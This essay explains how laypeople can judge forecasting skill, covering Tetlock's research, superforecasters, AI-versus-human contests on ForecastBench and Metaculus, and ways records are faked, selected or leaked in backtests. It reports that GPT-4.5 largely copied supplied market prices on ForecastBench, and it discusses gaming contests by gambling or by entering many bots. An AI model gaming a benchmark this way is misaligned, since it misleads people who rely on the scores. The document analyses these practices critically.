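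Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing and with simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend in a country would continue. He also divided the experts by their style of thinking into *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the main results, on a scale where the average expert is 0 and higher is better.

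| Source of the forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |

The statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best people struggled to explain more than 20%. Most of the signs a layperson might use to choose among the experts were worthless. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and better-known experts tended to do slightly worse. Hedgehogs even made worse predictions inside their own fields than outside them.

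In the book's study, specialists had trouble beating experts from other fields and simple extrapolation, but the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says commentators rarely mention the result about undergraduates. People often summarise the book as showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call an exaggeration. Tetlock's own summary, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, was that political experts are seriously overconfident.

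In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi goes further, arguing from research on expert performance in many fields that an expert's judgement is not good evidence at all. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time, but we reject such a watch because better ones are cheap. An adviser who is right 55% of the time on even-odds political questions provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2, which is weak but better than none. Tetlock's results give laypeople a reason to ask for an expert's record before deferring, and they show that records can differ a lot between people with similar credentials.

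### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's later work showed that some people forecast politics well. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that their team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

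*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the team ran during the tournament's first two years. The team randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, and gave some of them a course in probability that took about 45 minutes. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources and to beware of overconfidence. Both the course and the teamwork improved accuracy.

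After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of performers, 60 people whom they called *superforecasters*, in elite teams of 12. These teams easily beat every other group in the second year, when their members' scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found no fall towards the average in the following year either. Working with other strong forecasters probably helped, so the results don't show how well the same people would have done alone.

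IARPA used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halving the published averages for the second year puts them roughly on the scale from 0 to 1. These averages cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
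| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Everyone's forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached, but the superforecasters were already about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. The gap between those groups was about 0.1, and the tournament's 199 scored questions from the two years were more than enough to establish a gap that large. They would have been too few to detect a gap of 0.01 reliably.

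Better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, to know more about politics and to look for evidence against their own views. The best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than most people think possible in politics. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the difference between, say, 63% and 60% was informative.

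The project's official forecasts combined those of many volunteers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The method also moved the combined forecast further from 50% when past data supported it. If several people each say 70% for partly different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9). This method beat a simple average of a comparison group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

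The order of events is the most convincing part for laypeople. The researchers named the superforecasters before the second year's questions had answers, so nobody could have picked them with hindsight. A sceptic who attributed the first year's results to luck could have waited to see whether the superforecasters did well again. A demonstration of forecasting skill should look much like this.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, about subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear risk. The two groups did about equally well, so these results don't show that superforecasters should replace specialists. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated how fast AI would progress.

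### Forecasts that take decades to check

Political decisions can have effects that last for generations, so skill at forecasting the next three months may not be enough. *Expert Political Judgment* mostly covered events one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and some readers concluded that skill would disappear beyond five years, though the book had no data on that.

Tetlock had asked a few people about longer periods. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all these answers.

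Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well even over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% when a country went on to declare and test a weapon and 9% when it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. The specialists' Brier score was 0.05 and the others' was 0.08. Someone who knew in advance what proportion of the candidates would change status, but not which ones, would have scored 0.10. Specialists had no advantage on borders. Both groups scored 0.15 over 25 years, only slightly better than the 0.17 someone would have scored by knowing only the proportion of changes in advance.

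The authors admit they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the samples were tiny. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and well-informed people already suspected all three. But the results count against the claim that political foresight is impossible beyond a few years. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend on the subject, and being a specialist helps with some subjects but not others.

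The same study shows how badly a record can mislead about rare disasters. In 1997 the proliferation specialists thought nuclear war less likely over the next 10 and 25 years than the others did. No war came, so they scored 0.01 on average and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Because a single war would have reversed the ranking, its absence is weak evidence that the specialists had the better estimate. Avoiding such a war may be the most important thing a government does, but an AI system would need a record that included nuclear wars to prove its judgement of the risk.

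A layperson deciding whether to trust a system this year can't wait until 2050 either, but can check immediately whether its long-range forecasts are consistent. Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at a constant 1% a year, independently of earlier years, should put the risk over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adviser who gives that yearly figure and also says 5% for the century has made a mistake. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, though, and a language model could easily learn to produce consistent numbers without being any good at predicting war.

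Old published predictions are a poor substitute for new tests because few are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists examples, including a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Whether the prediction was right depends on a margin of error it didn't state.

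### Is there room above the best humans?

If the best humans already forecast politics about as well as is possible, no AI system can demonstrate superhuman skill at it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this is roughly the case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They believe most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random. They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so people could disagree about whether a modest AI lead would refute their prediction.

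Their scepticism grew out of earlier work in which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, they found serious methodological flaws in machine-learning models meant to predict civil wars. Other research on social data supports their view. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked the teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. They were slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

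The challenge shows that sophisticated methods can fail to extract much from a large dataset. The children's lives may still have been predictable from information the survey left out. A political forecaster can also look for new information, which the teams could not do.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves makes a similar case using prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that markets predicted American sports and film revenues only slightly better than simple statistical models did. He thinks most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years, though he allows that this may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

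Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) replies that sports leagues deliberately make results unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and rerun the football comparison using only games between strong and weak teams. The markets still had only a small advantage. But Alexander has better evidence from politics. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than answering 50% to everything. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. A limit on forecasting inferred from sports would therefore have been too low even for human forecasters.

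Alexander also tries to estimate how far above the best humans the limit might be, using analogies such as the gap between chess champions and chess computers. He concludes that if a market gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI might say 54% to 62% on average. For a well-calibrated system, that would mean a Brier score 0.02 to 0.06 better than the market's, a difference that would show up after 50 to 200 independent questions. Alexander admits that the calculation is rough, and there is no particular reason why forecasting should resemble chess. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

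Some human error is due to lack of time rather than randomness in the world. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that an AI system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on a hunch when they can't do the analysis, and a machine may not have to. AI systems are now about level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but that is compatible with either a low or a high limit on how accurate political forecasts can be.

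Politics also has a source of unpredictability that the weather lacks. As Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* observes, governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. If a widely trusted system forecasts an 80% chance of a coup, the government may arrest the plotters, and the system will get a poor score for a forecast that was correct when it was made. The more people trust a forecaster, the more often this will happen.

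Nobody can directly measure the best possible average score on a set of forecasting questions. It is the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions, where p is the chance that each event happens, but a single outcome doesn't reveal whether that chance was 70% or 95%. The chance also depends on what a forecaster could find out. Harford calculates that a typical superforecaster's score on the ForecastBench test is what someone would get by giving a probability of 68.9% to events that all happened. That is far from a perfect score, but we don't know how much of the gap any forecaster could close. A forecaster who beats the superforecasters proves that their score wasn't the best possible. If an AI system fails to beat them, laypeople won't know whether its judgement is no better or whether the events were too unpredictable for better judgement to improve the score.

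## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

By December 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has yet shown that they are more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, and from the forecasting site Metaculus. Both ask about events that haven't happened yet, so a system cannot have learned the answers from its training data. Epoch AI makes this point about the institute's test.

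### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, consists of regular rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from data such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites where people have already put a probability on the event. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

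Harford reports scores on an index where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. The specialised systems use language models as part of a longer process. The system from the company Cassi AI, for example, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

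In July 2026 the institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The institute judged the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, but they don't prove equality, since a test can easily miss a small difference.

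Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the institute's published code and data to show that the score for each market question is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. In August the average score was −0.0220 for Cassi's system and −0.0173 for the superforecasters. The system's lead was therefore only 0.0047, and each average had a margin of error of about 0.017.

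The published index can mislead people who follow it from month to month. If *a* is a forecaster's average difference from the market and *C* is the market's own average Brier score, the index for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(C + a))

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on this index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which raised C and lowered their score.

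### Professionals against bots

In its FutureEval contest, Metaculus compares bots with ten professional forecasters, who answer some of the same questions at the same time. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

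The bots and the professionals forecast the same 99 questions in spring 2026. Typical questions in the contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie. If a bill passes after the bots said 70% and the professionals said 80%, the bots score about −13.

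Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots' average scores for the first five seasons in which professionals took part, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the sixth.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
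| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is a rough calculation from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, and the professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons is small enough to be luck. These samples are too small to show who is slightly better, which can take many hundreds of questions, but they rule out a large advantage for either side. Even at the top of the spring interval, 2.37, the bots would typically have given about 2% more probability to what happened than the professionals did (say, 71.5% instead of 70%).

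The professionals look better when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, but in summer only four did. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because with so many contestants, luck will put some in the wrong order. The spring ranking also used total points, which penalised bots that missed questions. One of Preseen's bots came 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score per question would have put it fifth.

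Pooling the bots' forecasts seems to improve them if the pool is small. According to Metaculus, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Large pools did worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. A layperson who averaged every available bot's forecasts would therefore have done much worse than someone who consulted a few bots with good records.

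### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete as individuals. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. That summer, an AI won for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

The widely reported AI victory is weak evidence that AI is better. De Neufville reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, while the contest was still running. If those ten contestants had been equally skilled, an AI would have had a 50% chance of winning. Even if AI were far superior, that chance could at most have doubled. With only about fifty questions, luck also matters a great deal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that of the humans who finished in the spring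 top ten, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Even De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks these contests are more like exhibitions than stringent tests.

### Did the humans get a fair chance?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in humans staying ahead, has published the most detailed criticism of ForecastBench. *Not So Fast* argues that superforecasters and AI systems are no longer competing directly, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have been improving since. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered many questions in little time and did not work in teams. On average, about eight forecasters answered each question, while the company assigns at least 16 to even a basic client job.

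The institute accepts that its comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Until they do, superforecasters and newer AI systems have to be compared on market questions by how much each beats the market. The superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 in 2024, and Cassi's system has beaten it by 0.0220 on later questions. This comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. If AI traders have made prices more accurate, Cassi's result is more impressive than its margin suggests.

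Human forecasters may have improved too, because they now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The professionals on Metaculus also use language models. The "best humans" in these contests therefore have some help from AI, so comparisons with them may understate how far AI has overtaken people working without it.

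A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compares a single AI with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The complaint about old forecasts mostly doesn't apply to Metaculus, because its professionals compete again each season. Good Judgment praised it for this in July and pointed to the professionals' large lead in the 2024 and 2025 seasons, but that lead has since almost disappeared. The frozen baseline is a real flaw in ForecastBench, but it can't fully explain parity if a contest without the flaw gives nearly the same result. Good Judgment still has a point about teams. Superforecasters did their best work in the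 original tournaments when they could argue with one another and update their forecasts, and the 2024 round gave them little chance to do either.

### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows contestants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can get a decent score just by repeating that price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did something close to this. The institute found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspects that other systems do the same or look up live prices.

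Dominus compared forecasting entries with the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better, but about two of the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market would be expected to pass that test by luck alone.

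Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the contestants were given, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, so the test was harder than the description suggests. Copying the supplied price would have scored 70.9 on the index. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard scored higher than that, and most of the rest scored lower.

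Dominus also argues that we can judge the two leading entries without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. This seems right for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for coming top on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on largely the same data.

Copying the market price can't explain how a forecaster scores well above it, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. So the charge of copying doesn't show that the leading AI had an unfair advantage. But it does mean that parity on market questions is parity at improving an existing forecast, which Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to do slightly. Many political questions have no betting market to supply that forecast.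 The institute's own simple test models scored 68.1 on market questions with the prices and 51.5 without them, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Specialised systems that can search for news would presumably do better than that without prices, but ForecastBench doesn't show by how much.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with a decision in September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than the superforecasters'. Showing that superforecasters have better judgement than the market would take many more decisions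 like that.

### Which questions, and how far ahead

Only some of this evidence is about politics. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders consider them nearly decided. Metaculus writes its own questions, on elections and geopolitics but also on sports, business and cryptocurrency. An average across these subjects could hide an AI lead in one and a human lead in another. In July, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else.

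*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket on the day before the US midterm elections. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. The superforecasters would also be ahead if it were counted as a Republican win. But about 40% of the gap comes from Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. Sixteen races are also a small sample, and a national swing affects them all because they were held on the same day. No AI system took part, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether one would have done better.

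These tests also mostly cover the near future. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but those that have resolved so far are mainly the ones with the shortest horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved between January and May. These tests can show whether a system can predict if a pension bill will pass this session, but not whether it can predict the state of the pension fund in 2040. Waiting may not solve this, because a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036, when the system that made it will be long obsolete.

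### A subject that both humans and AI got wrong

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved at least one of them.

One such miss proves little, because events that good forecasters put at 5% should happen one time in twenty. A pattern of misses is more worrying, and Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, while the economist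 Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute did better by extending the trend in its own results, which pointed to November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

One explanation is that forecasters, human or AI, rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections, but poorly for events without precedent, such as the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and for technologies whose progress keeps accelerating.

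A contest between humans and AI does not reveal a mistake that both make. A forecast of 5% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.9025. Over 100 questions, that one miss worsens each side's average by about 0.009, so the gap between them stays the same. A legislature preparing for AI's effects on science could have consulted the best humans and the best machines in summer 2026, found that they agreed, and been badly misled. Accuracy can also differ greatly between subjects, so an AI's overall record is a poor reason to trust its forecasts about AI.

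### What a layperson may infer

A layperson can reasonably treat the best specialised AI systems as roughly equal to top human forecasters at predicting whether something will happen in the next few months. If one of these systems gives a minimum wage bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the session, its forecast deserves about as much weight as the same forecast from a panel of superforecasters. The evidence is unusually open to inspection, and Dominus, an outsider, could recompute the ForecastBench scores and find problems with how people interpreted them.

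The same trust does not automatically extend to an everyday chatbot. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones and will match top humans by the end of 2026, but a layperson should check whether the particular system has a track record. The trust also doesn't extend to questions about what would happen if the bill passed. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the institute tested them about a year ago.

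Alexander states that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans, but the evidence supports only "equal". Start-ups have reported large trading profits, but these reports don't show that AI is better, because outsiders can rarely see the full record behind them. A clear lead in a live contest would be much better evidence. In a season like Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the bots would have needed a score of about 3.6 for their lead to be statistically significant. To score that, they would typically have had to give nearly 4% more probability to what happened than the professionals did. Good Judgment has proposed a harder contest, in which humans and AI would publicly update their forecasts over several time horizons, on questions chosen by decision-makers. If an AI system won that contest twice by a wide margin, even people who have never made a forecast would have good reason to think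 it was better than the humans.

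## How a record of success can be faked or selected

A swindler who knows nothing about politics writes to 1,024 people about an upcoming vote on a bill, telling half of them that it will pass and half that it will fail. After the vote, the swindler drops the 512 people who received the wrong prediction and repeats the process with the rest for another bill. After ten bills and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row.

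The person who received ten correct predictions could check that every letter arrived before the vote and still be fooled. Ten correct predictions would normally be hard to explain by luck, but the swindler was certain to produce them for somebody. The recipient couldn't see the letters sent to other people, so the evidence looked the same as it would have if the swindler had real foresight.

Derren Brown's *The System* (2008), a British television programme, showed how a winning record can be selected, using horse races. It followed a single mother from London who received tips from Brown, a stage magician, and won every time. After five wins, she was ready to bet her savings on the next race. Brown had started with 7,776 people (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6) and divided them among the six horses in each race, keeping only the winners, so that after five races one person had won them all.

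### The best of many entrants

The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 people independently guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, the chance that at least one gets them all right is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 63%. The usual correction is to multiply the probability that one guesser would do so well by the number who tried. If N people guess k questions each, the chance of a perfect record among them is at most

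N / 2ᵏ

To keep the chance of a perfect record by random guessing below 5% on yes-or-no questions, a single entrant needs five correct answers in a row, the best of 1,024 needs 15, and the best of a million needs 25. Correcting for the number of entrants therefore takes few extra questions if everybody knows that number. Laypeople usually don't, because they hear about the winner and not the others.

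Luck can also produce large leads in scored contests. Suppose 100 equally good forecasters answer 50 questions, and luck moves each one's Brier score by about 0.1 per question, as in the earlier example of two rival forecasters. Each forecaster's average score then has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The best of the 100 will typically beat the group's average by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.035. Alexander roughly estimated that the best possible AI could beat a market by 0.02 to 0.06, so the winner of a single contest could look superhuman by luck. The remedy is to test the winner again on new questions, as Tetlock's team did with its superforecasters.

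Entrants can improve their chances of winning by gambling. Suppose the answers to all 100 questions in a contest depend on which party wins an evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, which is much worse on average but gives an even chance of a perfect score. A developer who secretly enters one bot for each party is certain to have a bot with a perfect score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, report that the winner of a 2022 contest admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first. They don't know whether AI forecasters do this, but they recommend testing them over several separate periods so that no single election decides the result.

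### What a developer can leave out

An AI developer can run the mailed-predictions swindle without posting a letter, and has other options too:

- The developer can run a thousand versions of a system, with different instructions or random settings, and publish only the one that did best. Each version may cost a few dollars.
- The developer can choose easy questions. A system that gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, though it knows only how many cardinals there are.
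- The developer can word predictions vaguely and judge them afterwards. If a system predicts that a bill "will run into serious trouble", its owner can claim success if the bill fails, and also if it passes narrowly. Precise wording helps, but somebody still has to apply it. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.
- The developer can stay silent about failures. A company that runs twenty tests and announces the best one may not say anything false. Start-ups whose systems lose money tend to close, so the public mostly hears from those that did well.

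These tricks work because the public sees only a selected part of the track record and takes it for the whole. None of them requires changing a forecast after the event.

### Backtests that contain the answers

A live test can take months, so developers often use a *backtest*, a test on questions whose answers are already known. They ask the system to forecast as if it were, for example, January 2024. This lets them score thousands of questions in a day, but the answers can leak into the test.

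Web search is one source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 393 old Metaculus questions to test Google's filter, which should return only pages from before a chosen date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article, but the page also listed related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023.

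An older model that read only pages without leaked answers had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time (lower is better). With the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.11. The researchers ran this comparison on 93 questions for which they had already found a page with the answer, so leaks would improve the average score in a full backtest by less.

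A model may also remember the answer from its training data, and telling it to ignore what it remembers only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 477 questions to nine models, all now old, and told them to use only what they could have known before 2023. The models still did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the news covers those events heavily.

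A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answers, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since more than 98% of it did not refer to later events.

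Even the choice of questions can leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A system that knows the grading takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, were similarly easy.

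Even a partial leak can distort a score badly. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 40%, for a penalty of 0.36. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 70% and the penalty falls to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that halving the error in this way removes three quarters of the penalty.

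Testers often look for leaked answers by checking whether a model does better on questions settled before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions settled after that point, so no answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did suspiciously better on the older questions, because models know more about the world as it was near the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. A tester also needs a reference, such as the scores of a similar model whose training ended earlier. Using such references, they found no significant leakage, at the dates they tested, in five models that the simple check would have flagged. A backtest can therefore be sound even though a layperson can't tell that from its score.

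The investment firm Bridgewater tried to deal with this problem. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firm's system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already been settled. The team built a tool to detect leaks and also tested the system on open prediction markets, where there were no answers to leak. The system did about as well as the market there. This live test was small, but a sceptic would find it the hardest part of the evidence to dismiss.

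### Thirty-five dollars into two million

Trading profits come from live bets, so a model can't have remembered the answers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes meeting a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the story.

If a record of turning $35 into $2 million by betting is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. When prices are fair, people who start with $35 will still have $35 on average, however they bet, so each has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. Even if a thousand people had tried, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck is below 2%.

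But outsiders can't see how many accounts the company opened, whether it added money along the way or which bets made the profit. It is also unclear what skill the profit would demonstrate. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find one badly priced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. A fast and diligent trader could make a fortune from such markets without judging any hard question better than a superforecaster. The company, Preseen, has had good but uneven results in the Metaculus Cup, which look closer to parity with top humans than one might expect from a 57,000-fold return.

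### Passing a test without knowing anything

All the tricks so far depend on hiding something or on leaked answers. Economists have shown that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass many tests without either.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain every day, and the test is whether the average forecast matches how often it rains. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple way to pass. The forecaster says 100% whenever past forecasts were too low on average, and 0% whenever they were too high. The average forecast then approaches the true frequency, though the individual forecasts are absurd.

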